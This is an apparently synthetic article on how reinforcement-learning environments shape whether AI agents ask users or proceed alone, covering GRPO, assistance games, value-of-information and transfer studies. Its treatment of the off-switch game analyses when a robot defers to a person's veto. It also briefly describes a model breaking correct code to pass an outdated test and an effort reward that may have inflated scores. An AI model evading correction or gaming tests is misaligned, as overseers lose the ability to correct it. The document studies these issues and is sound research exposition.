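# Reinforcement-learning environments and the balance between assistive and autonomous AI

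## Training environments and the question of what they change

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. It helps turn a model that writes plausible text into an agent, a model that carries out jobs with many steps, such as repairing software, filling in a spreadsheet or operating a phone.

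In most reinforcement-learning tasks, the model gets complete instructions, works alone until it finishes, and then has its result checked. In a smaller number, the model must consult a person, usually a simulated one, as it works. It is unclear how much the choice between these kinds of task matters. Training on tasks that involve people might produce a model with different abilities, or competence might be general enough that a model trained to work alone can help a person just as well.

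### The training loop

For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the growing trade in training tasks. In the basic procedure they describe, the model receives a task and a set of actions, then makes several attempts. A grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt, and the scores determine how to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that control its behaviour. Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, splits this into two alternating steps, sampling a batch of attempts with the current model and then computing a weight update from them. Each attempt runs in its own fresh copy of the software so that its edits cannot affect other attempts.

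The most common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage (r − m) / s, where m is the group's average reward and s the standard deviation. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the words and commands in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time.

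This recipe scores the whole attempt, so a good decision at step 12 and a pointless one at step 13 get the same credit. That is a problem when attempts are long. Wolfe reports that the developers of the model GLM-5.2 switched to PPO, a method in which a second network estimates the value of individual steps. Neither method contains anything about people or autonomy, so anything the model learns about them has to come from the setting and the score.

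### Environment, task, grader, harness

An environment is the setting in which a model practises, made up of the actions it can take and their results. Examples include a copy of a code repository and an imitation of Airbnb. A task is one objective within an environment, together with a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores an attempt. In the imitation Airbnb, a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader would check the answer.

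*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same division between environment and task. It defines an environment as a triple (S, A, P), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of possible actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A task adds a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount on later rewards and a stopping point, so one environment can be used for any number of tasks.

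The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, standing instructions and control loop. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and stops the process when the job is over. NVIDIA's *Environments* describes an agent as a model plus a harness, but counts the harness as part of the environment. Keeping the harness and the environment separate is better here because changing the harness alone can alter how a model deals with its user.

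In an autonomous environment, the model gets its instructions at the start and works to the end without further input from a person. In an interactive environment, a real or simulated person holds information or makes decisions that the model needs during the work. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, an interactive environment adds sending a message to the actions in A, and the person's replies become part of P. The same learning algorithm can train a model in either environment.

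### One bug in two forms

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers. Lightrun's *TimeSeries*, a copy of an Astropy bug report, describes a table of measurements with two columns, time and flux, that the user has marked as required. Removing the flux column should produce an error about a missing required column, but Astropy instead gives the error "expected 'time' as the first columns but found 'time'". The report explains both behaviours and includes six lines of code that trigger the fault.

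In the autonomous form, the model gets the full report and the code as it stood before the repair. It reads and edits files, runs programs and submits a fix. Tests that the model has not seen then determine the reward. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 such jobs, follows this format. Human reviewers checked its reports for completeness. Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found that 39% of the reports in the original SWE-bench were too vague to show what a successful fix would look like, as cited in King and Flanigan's *Dialogue-SWEBench* (2026).

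The interactive version makes the reports vague again. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to cut such reports from an average of 194 words to 11. The Astropy report becomes a remark that removing a column gives a confusing error, with the message attached. The task is now underspecified, meaning that its instructions leave out something the result depends on. A second language model simulates the user and answers questions from the full report. In the session reproduced in the paper, the agent spent 14 turns trying to trigger the error and failed, because removing a column causes no error unless someone has marked it as required. The agent then asked which sequence of operations had led to the message. The simulated user listed the steps, and the agent wrote a correct fix.

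The reward in this version covers the user's effort as well as the result. If the user could answer every question straight from the full report, the attempt earns a bonus of 0.05. Each question the user cannot answer subtracts 0.1, and each one that would require the user to read code or documentation subtracts 0.5, so a perfect result that needed one such question loses about half its value. A further term rewards the model for respecting the user's preferences, such as being asked one question at a time. To save computing costs, Sun and colleagues trained the model on a smaller task, naming the functions that need changing, and used the complete repair only for testing.

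| | Autonomous form | Interactive form |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | Full report with code that triggers the fault | One vague sentence and the error message |
| Who holds the missing details | Nobody; the report is complete | The simulated user |
| Actions | Read, edit, run, submit | The same, plus asking the user |
| Reward | The result | The result, the user's effort and the user's preferences |
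| Length of the job | However long the repair takes | The repair plus the conversation, though a good answer can shorten the repair |

Conversation need not make a job longer. King and Flanigan converted all 500 SWE-bench Verified jobs into conversational ones by hiding the report and adding a "message_user" action, and kept the original tests as the grader. Across four models, a standard harness took an average of 61 steps per job. Two harnesses with instructions that encouraged dialogue took about 50, even though their agents exchanged more messages with the user. On a sample of 50 jobs, cutting off the user's replies after the opening message lowered the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini from 68% to 40%.

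The same conversion works for computer use. In one *MobileWorld* task (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a phone agent must email "Hello" to Kevin, whose address is not on the phone. Besides tapping, scrolling and typing, the agent has an "ask_user" action, which reaches a simulated user who has the address. The autonomous counterpart, *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has 32,112 generated tasks in 110 environments. Each consists of an instruction, a starting state and a program that scores the final state from 0 to 1. A filter removes tasks with ambiguous instructions, which *MobileWorld* includes deliberately. The filter has a practical motive, because training at scale needs outcomes that a program can check, a condition that *Qwen-CUA* (2026) sets for every training task. But a program can still check outcomes when instructions are vague. In Kevin's case, the grader checks which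 message the email app sent.

### Skill, disposition and the performance of a team

Most of the phone-operating models that Kong and colleagues tested without an additional planning model scored below 10% on the tasks that need the user. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with "ask_user" among its actions, which scored 37.5%, 32.1 points above earlier models of that type. Its training also differed in many other ways, so the interactive tasks cannot explain the whole gain. If they explain much of it, they may have taught the model a skill that earlier models lacked, such as recognising that an address was missing. Or the earlier models may have been able to recognise this but carried on anyway, in which case the training changed the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do by default as distinct from what it can do when told to.

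One way to tell whether a model lacks an ability or isn't using it is to change its instructions without changing its weights. GPT-5-mini solved 34.3% of King and Flanigan's interactive tasks with a standard harness, 54.2% with instructions that encouraged it to resolve ambiguity by asking, and 58.8% with instructions to keep a running list of details still unknown. The tools were the same in all three cases, so the model evidently already had much of the ability but wasn't using it.

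Instructions did not fix everything. In one session, the larger GPT-5 sent its user a long list of questions, got answers to two, and never returned to an unanswered one that the software fix depended on. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about vague software reports. It averaged 3.0 questions per job, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and still reached 88% of the success rate possible with full reports. Whether a model asks seems to depend mostly on disposition, while picking the question that matters seems to depend more on skill, though the two are hard to separate in a single score.

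Another distinction is between solo performance, how well a model does a task by itself, and team performance, how well a person and a model do it together. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) complain that the field mainly measures solo performance. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which making a model more accurate on its own could make the team worse, because people found it harder to predict the model and to judge when to rely on it. *CentaurEval* (2025) sets coding tasks that neither a person nor a model can do well alone. The tasks contain real-world context that the agent can't handle and enough routine work to make doing everything by hand inefficient.

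Scores from environments with a simulated user, like that of Sun and colleagues, are only indirect evidence about team performance. Kulveit and colleagues warn that language models standing in for people probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue, emotions and variety. They recommend using simulated users for quick screening and real participants for the final evaluation.

### Three answers and a test

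On the separate-skills view, assistance and autonomy draw on partly different abilities. Kulveit and colleagues list some that solo benchmarks seldom measure: spotting gaps in one's own knowledge, expressing uncertainty, adapting to a partner's expertise, and helping the partner learn. A model gets little practice at these in tasks with complete instructions and nobody to talk to. King and Flanigan also call dialogue a distinct dimension of performance. In their tests, GPT-5-mini did as well as GPT-5 overall (58.8% against 58.0% with the best harness), although GPT-5 was better on the harder engineering problems. People who hold this view can still accept that the abilities overlap a lot, since a model that cannot fix a bug is little help to a user who needs it fixed.

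The general-skill view holds that ability serves assistance and autonomous work equally well, whichever the model acquired it for. On this view, planning, recovering from mistakes and working out what an instruction means are useful in both, and a person is one more source of information in the environment. The supporting evidence is transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks the model did not train on. Wang and colleagues trained two models on their generated tasks, which raised scores on a desktop benchmark by 7.6 and 10.4 points. The same models gained 3.7 and 2.0 points on a browser benchmark kept out of training. *RecreationWorld* (2026) reports initial evidence of similar transfer to outside coding and computer-use benchmarks. But these results show transfer only between kinds of autonomous work, with smaller gains on the browser benchmark, and the general-skill view also requires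 transfer to work with people.

On the habits view, training tasks mostly change what a model does by default. A capable model already knows how to ask a useful question. Training without users makes it tend to carry on without asking, and training with users makes it tend to check in, but a clear instruction overrides either habit. GPT-5-mini improved when given new instructions, as expected on this view. The choice of environments would still matter to users, since most of them never write special instructions, but a developer could easily correct a bad choice.

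Researchers could test these views by pairing people with models that perform equally well alone but were trained on different kinds of tasks. Solo performance has to be equal because a stronger model will usually make a stronger team, however it was trained. If the general-skill view is right, the teams should do equally well. If the separate-skills view is right, the teams should perform differently even when all the models have good instructions for working with a person. If habits are the explanation, the difference should appear at default settings and largely vanish under those instructions. Researchers would therefore need to run the comparison both with and without the instructions.

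Kulveit and colleagues propose a suitable design in which participants work on real software issues in four conditions: the person alone, the model alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns at a distance. Researchers could match models by their scores when working alone, and use the person-alone condition as a baseline for measuring what the model adds.

Sun and colleagues provide a small approximation. With full reports, their model repaired 55.8% of 100 jobs before training and about 53% afterwards. With vague reports and a simulated user, it went from 29% to about 36%. The gap between the two conditions narrowed from 27 points to 17 while solo performance fell slightly, which is hard to square with a strict general-skill view. However, the study compares the model only with itself before training. A better comparison would be with a copy given the same amount of training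 on autonomous tasks. The result also doesn't separate skill from habit, because the model went from 0.1 exchanges with the user per job to 1.8, and much of the gain may have come simply from asking at all.

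## Why an environment can teach a model to ask or to proceed

Sun and colleagues trained a model that learned to consult its user because the reward made questions worthwhile. Asking has a drawback, so it is worthwhile only if the user knows something that the model needs and can't get more easily elsewhere. Most autonomous environments are designed with complete instructions, so the user has no further information that the model needs.

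### Known and hidden objectives

In the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, an agent maximises a fixed reward. If the agent is unsure what the reward is and has no way to find out, it can average over the rewards it considers possible and act exactly as if that average were the true reward. It therefore has no reason to ask about its objective.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different model, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that stands for what the person wants. Only the person observes θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.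 Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by revealing it, so the environment needs no separate reward for asking or teaching.

In their small example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Without information about θ, the robot should make 50 of each, worth 50 in total. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its average estimate of θ drops to 1/6, and 90 staples are worth 75 on average. Averaged over the three cases, watching the person raises the value of the robot's output from 50 to about 67.

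The person can also gain by teaching. At θ = 0.49, making two staples earns slightly more than making one of each (1.02 against 1). But suppose the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more staples, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of both, worth 50. Then the person should make one of each. In environments with simulated users, the simulated user usually answers questions but doesn't change its behaviour to teach the model. These environments are also far richer than the early assistance games. The environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10^400 possible goals, while the early games had around ten or fewer.

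*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, uses this approach to study deference. A robot can take an action, announce the action and wait for permission, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, acting immediately is worth 0.4 on average. A person who knows the action's value will block it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 on average. The advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of the action's value.

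The difference also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they decide wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.7 − e, so the robot does better to act once e exceeds 0.3. The paper's extreme case is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. The game also has no penalty for waiting, which makes deference look better than it often is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot too uncertain about the person's wishes will defer so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

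### One request with two readings

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a table by date. Among users who write this, 70% want the newest entries first and 30% want the oldest first. The agent can sort perfectly in either order. The reward is 1 for the order the user wanted and 0 for the other, minus 0.1 if the agent asks a question.

Acting on the more likely reading earns 0.7 on average. Asking earns 0.9, because the agent then always gets the order right but loses 0.1 for the question. If the request had specified "newest first", acting would earn 1 and asking would still earn 0.9.

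Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let V(b) be the expected reward of the best available action under the agent's current beliefs b. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y stands for the agent's beliefs after hearing y. The agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question. For the vague request the value is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so asking pays at any cost below 0.3. For the complete request the value is zero.

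Small changes to the environment change which choice is better:

| Situation | Vague request: act | Vague request: ask | Complete request: act | Complete request: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question costs 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Questions are free | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A question costs 0.1 and nobody answers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| As in the first row, but the user corrects a wrong result at a cost of 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

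If an environment doesn't penalize questions, asking is never worse than acting, so the reward does nothing to discourage pointless questions. If nobody answers, asking never helps, and training on vague requests teaches the model to guess the most common meaning. Vague instructions alone therefore give a model no reason to ask. Guessing is reasonable when the user can easily correct a mistake, such as a table sorted the wrong way, but less so when the mistake may be permanent, such as a deleted database.

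### What the training update does with these rewards

Suppose every request in training is complete, and the model asks an unnecessary question in two of its eight attempts at a task. Those two attempts score 0.9 and the other six score 1, so the average is 0.975 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, gives each attempt with a question an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58, so the update makes asking less likely.

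The push is strong for such a small cost, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A question that cost 0.01 would produce the same advantages. Things are different on a task that the model fails half the time. There, most of the spread comes from success and failure, and a cost of 0.1 lowers an attempt's advantage by only about 0.2, compared with 2.3 in the first case. So the pressure against asking is greatest on jobs the model has already mastered. (Some autonomous environments have no action for asking at all. Training there never penalises a question, but it also never rewards one.)

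Training can still discourage asking when requests are vague. Suppose the simulated user means the same thing in all eight attempts, and two attempts again ask while six guess "newest first". In 70% of tasks the guess is right, and asking gets an advantage of −1.73. In the other 30% the guess is wrong, and asking gets +1.73. The average is about −0.69, so the update discourages asking even though asking earns more reward on average. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average would be +0.15. It also becomes positive if the environment draws the user's meaning separately for each attempt, because guesses in the same group then sometimes fail. A designer could easily build an environment that discourages asking while believing that the reward favours it.

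Once a model has stopped asking, training also has no successful questions to reinforce. If a user wanted the oldest first and all eight attempts guess "newest first", they all score 0.

If a model cannot tell vague requests from complete ones, whether it should ask or act depends on v, the share of requests that are vague. Always asking earns 0.9, and always acting earns 0.7v + (1 − v), or 1 − 0.3v, so asking is better only if v is more than a third. Suppose two copies of this model are equally good at sorting tables and at asking questions, but 20% of one copy's training requests are vague and 40% of the other's are. The first should learn to act and the second to ask. Someone who saw only their behaviour might conclude that one of them lacked a skill.

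A model that can tell vague requests from clear ones does better than either copy. It asks when the request is vague and acts when it is clear, which earns 1 − 0.1v. With half the requests vague, that is 0.95, compared with 0.9 for always asking and 0.85 for always acting. The best policy under this reward therefore includes both assistance and autonomy. The model doesn't need to detect vague requests perfectly. It should ask whenever it estimates a greater than one-third chance that a request is vague.

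This narrows the disagreement between the three views. If a model already notices gaps in its instructions, training only has to change what it does about them, as the habits view holds. If it doesn't, it first has to learn to notice them, which is closer to the separate-skills view.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward for questions with and without an answer. On maths questions that have an answer, the model earns 1 for getting it right, 0 for getting it wrong and −1 for declining. On questions that have no answer, it earns nothing for answering, 0.3 for declining, and the full reward only if it declines and also identifies the missing information. A model that always declined or never declined would therefore miss out on reward.

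### The most accurate model as a teammate

Asking is only one way in which a good partner may differ from a good solo worker. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a case without any conversation. A model gives a recommendation and a confidence level, and a person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the case costs the person λ in effort and gives the right answer with probability a. The person should accept when the confidence is at least

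a − λ / (1 + β).

If the person is always right, the effort subtracts 0.5 from the team's score and a mistake subtracts 1, this threshold is 0.75. The person ignores recommendations below it, and the team scores 0.5 whether the model was right or wrong, so accuracy on those cases doesn't help the team. A model trained for the team can give up that accuracy in exchange for more confident, correct answers on cases where the person will rely on them.

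They trained linear models and small neural networks on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained each model once for accuracy and once for team utility. Training for team utility raised expected utility, which they calculated from the model's own probabilities, in 10 of 12 comparisons. On the hospital data, the linear model's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, while expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760.

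The team's actual utility, however, fell in all eight comparisons on real datasets. On the same hospital data, it fell from 0.800 to 0.765. On one of the credit datasets, the linear model trained for the team became uncertain about everything. Its accuracy dropped from 73% to 48%, and it left every case to the person, which gave an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.487. An exhaustive search over simplified datasets found linear models that achieved higher actual utility, but the gains on the real data were at most 0.007.

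So the mathematics supports answering "no" to the title's question, but the experiments give little reason to think the effect is large. They also involved no people and assumed that people follow the threshold. The conflict arises partly because a simple model can't be right everywhere, so reducing its errors in some cases can mean accepting more in others. This trade-off is smaller for a language model that is right more often and has lower confidence when it is wrong.

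### Questions when attention is scarce

A fixed penalty of 0.1 per question leaves out most of what makes a question good or bad. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a penalty of 1, plus up to 1 if it is hard to read and up to 1 if it is avoidable, for instance because the user has already given the answer. A language model scores both additional penalties. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human annotators agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which was more tiring.

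Eight models attempted customer-service and shopping tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Limiting the models to one, two or three questions per task reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively, and the models kept 86–94% of the reward they earned without a limit. But models that asked nothing already earned much of that reward, and the limits preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that asking added.

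The models differed greatly in how much they gained from a question. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and xAI's Grok-4.6 gained 7.3–7.8 points of reward per unit of attention, while no other model gained more than 3.3. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. This ability did not simply follow from being good at the tasks. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest reward without asking but ranked sixth in gain per unit of attention. This is some evidence for the separate-skills view, but the eight models differ in every aspect of their training, so comparing them can't establish where the skill came from.

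Other results suggest that models have much of the ability needed to decide when to ask, but don't use it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probability of each thing the user might mean, imagine the answers to possible questions, and apply the value-of-information rule. Without any training, this method matched or beat rules with hand-tuned confidence thresholds in 18 of 20 conditions.

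*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cases where the user can correct the agent afterwards. In simulated household tasks, the extended method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could correct wrong answers, it also needed fewer questions and corrections in total than any other method compared.

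Reasoning alone did not have this effect. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and it seemed to use the extra reasoning on its answer instead. Training on complete tasks could produce such a habit, but the study doesn't test that explanation. In both studies, the surrounding software made the model go through the calculation, so the results show that models can supply the estimates, but not that they would properly weigh whether to ask on their own.

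Deciding whether to ask gets harder when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search old records for a missing detail, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on that detail. An agent with nothing else to do may do best to search first and ask only if that fails. If it has one more piece of independent work, it may do best to ask immediately, because the person can reply while it works. In one numerical example, the extra work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question when they find the answer themselves can also lower the total cost while increasing interruptions, so a low number of questions is a poor sign of good judgement.

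Which question the person should answer first can also depend on the other agents. In one example, the person should answer urgent task A before task B. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, B should come first, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records and leave the person free.

They also tried this with real language-model agents on purchasing decisions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, a policy that took the other agents into account cost 11.2% less on average than one that treated each agent separately, although the savings varied widely across the ten trials. When the person was always available and searching was just as expensive, it saved nothing. An environment with one agent and a simulated user who always replies immediately contains none of these trade-offs, so a model can't learn them there. A program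 that coordinates the agents could handle them instead.

### How far the lesson carries

All these calculations identify the behaviour that scores best on a given set of tasks. But several behaviours can score equally well on those tasks and differ in other situations, and theory cannot predict which one a large model will learn.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a model that asks too much. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The samples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking something before answering.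 Gopher learned this behavior from its prompt, without any change to its weights, but reinforcement learning on only vague tasks would leave the same ambiguity.

More varied training fixed a similar fault in another of their experiments. In a simple game, an agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, learned to collect shields. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting the apples that earned reward. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

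By analogy, a mixture of vague and complete tasks should help a model learn when to ask. But the game agent was trained only on its game, whereas a language model has also been trained on many conversations in which people ask each other what they mean. After training on vague software reports, it might also ask about a vague email, or it might ask only about software, and its training score would be the same in either case.

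## Training experiments across different kinds of autonomous work

Researchers cannot predict from theory how a model will behave outside its training tasks, so they train models on one kind of work and test them on another. If competence is general, practice at office work should make a model better at programming. Experiments that use autonomous work for both training and testing are the simplest, because a program can grade all of it. Their results range from large gains to large losses.

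### From office work to software

The most striking transfer comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web research, file management and similar work. None involved software engineering. A typical job of this kind is to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The model has to find the contracts, collect usage figures from each tool's dashboard, convert monthly and annual prices to a common basis, and notice if a rarely used tool supports something important. Successful attempts usually took 30–40 turns of tool use.

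After training, the model's success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 office tasks that were not used in training. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software tasks that require changes to several files, it rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more tasks completed. If the two test runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of this second gain is about 2.2 points, so chance variation in the test is unlikely to explain it.

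*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports more tests of the same trained model. The model gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools), 3.5 on a test of function calling, 2.8 on command-line work, and 5.3 on a customer-service benchmark with a simulated user. The Toolathlon gain is the weakest evidence of transfer, since the training tasks reused some of that benchmark's tools. The model got slightly worse on two parts of the function-calling test.

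### What changed in the model's work

To see what the model had learned, Ritchie and colleagues compared its attempts at the same tasks before and after training, with the same prompt and harness. They used 103 tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved, 77 of them software tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, traced each failure to the earliest point where the attempt went wrong. The researchers checked its reports against the raw records and sorted the recurring differences into four behaviours.

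They call the first "goal formation", which means turning the overall aim into the right immediate target. One task asked how often clicks on a home page led to store views. The original model divided clicks by store views, got rates above 100%, wrote that this was strange, and continued anyway. The trained model divided store views by clicks. "State construction" means gathering and retaining the relevant facts. When a report needed figures from spreadsheet cells containing formulas, the original model discarded the cells as non-numeric, while the trained model reopened the file and read the calculated values.

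Goal stability means keeping to the overall requirements while fixing a local problem. In a course-planning task, every course had to be at second-year level. The original model identified STAT1010 as breaking this rule, but chose it anyway while repairing an overloaded semester. In a software job, it wrote a correct parser and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. The fourth behaviour is verification. In a library task, the original model listed 44 books after reading only part of the catalogue, and checked only that list. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and confirmed both contained the same 347 authors.

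These pairs show how the model improved, but they include only improvements. If the 77 software cases come from the same run as the scores, a net gain of 42 means that the trained model also failed about 35 jobs that the original had solved, and the analysis leaves those out. (The office figures suggest that the cases may come from more than one run, because 12 newly solved tasks is more than the 11 that a score of 27.5% implies.)

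Counts over all 731 software jobs avoid this selection. After training, the share of attempts that ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The share of retrieved text that the model had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and the average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. So the trained model worked differently on software jobs, including those it failed.

The doubling in testing fits the habits view at least as well as the general-skill view, because the original model already ran tests in more than a third of its attempts. Instructing the original model to test its work and reread the requirements would show how much of the gain requires training.

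Some of the change may also come from a direct reward for effort. An attempt that met fewer than half of the grader's criteria could earn 0.05 for each tool call, up to six, plus 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. An attempt that met one criterion in ten could therefore earn 0.40 instead of 0.10. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the improvement in attempting and finishing tasks, and they did not train a model without the effort reward. They point out that the reward had no explicit term for forming the right goal or running tests.

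The original model solved too few office tasks to learn much from reinforcement learning alone, so Surge AI first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. The trained model may have learned some of its working methods from those attempts rather than from its own practice in the environment. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning.

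### Coding tasks and "a way of finishing work"

Surge AI's next experiment used reinforcement learning alone. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 changes to code repositories and 700 jobs in a command-line environment. Experts wrote the tasks and listed the requirements in detail, but the model could not see the checks of the requested behaviour. The reward was

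R = K · (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N,

where each F is the result of one check of the requested behaviour, from 0 to 1. K is 1 if every test of existing behaviour still passes and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a job has 12 checks of a new feature and 100 tests of existing behaviour. An attempt that passes 3 of the 12 checks and all 100 tests earns a reward of 0.25, but one that passes all 12 checks and fails one of the 100 tests earns 0. The command-line jobs had no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward was the share of criteria met.

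Partial credit matters most on hard jobs. If a model solves a job 5% of the time and only complete success counts, all eight attempts in a group of eight will fail about 66% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from that group. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025), training with a pass-or-fail reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a small set of software tasks from 4% to 4.2%, while rewarding the share of tests passed raised it to 22%.

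Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six outside benchmarks in the study:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
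| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

Three of the intervals include zero, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon is four tasks out of 20. Pooling the five independent sets of tasks (Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3) gives stronger evidence, since a gain this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, so the training tasks cannot have been written to match them. Two used harnesses that the model had never trained with, and SWE-Marathon consists of builds that take hours, far longer than anything in training.

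Two of the starting scores come from public leaderboards. For DeepSWE, the leaderboard score is 31.0%, but Surge AI got 26.5% when it ran the original model itself. This 4.5-point gap shows how noisy a benchmark with 113 tasks can be. The reported gain is measured from the higher score, which makes it smaller.

The original model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the new behaviour, and 84% of failed attempts broke nothing. In one job with 20 listed requirements, the original model built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification said and passed every test.

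Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts on newly solved tasks and found four differences. The trained model implemented every requirement, tested its work against the specification rather than against its own implementation, protected existing behaviour, and produced its own evidence when it had nothing to check against. For example, when it had to write a decompressor without a reference program, it first wrote a compressor to generate test files. Despite the extra checking, its median attempt on DeepSWE took 98 steps, compared with 150 before training.

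They conclude that the model gained little domain knowledge and mostly learned "a way of finishing work". This is a reasonable account of the compression case, since the training tasks had nothing to do with compression. Their explanation of how the model learned this is less well supported. They match each behaviour to a feature of the tasks. For example, they link the model's protection of existing code to the rule that any breakage earns 0, but they did not train a model without that rule to see if the behaviour disappeared.

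### Variety within one domain

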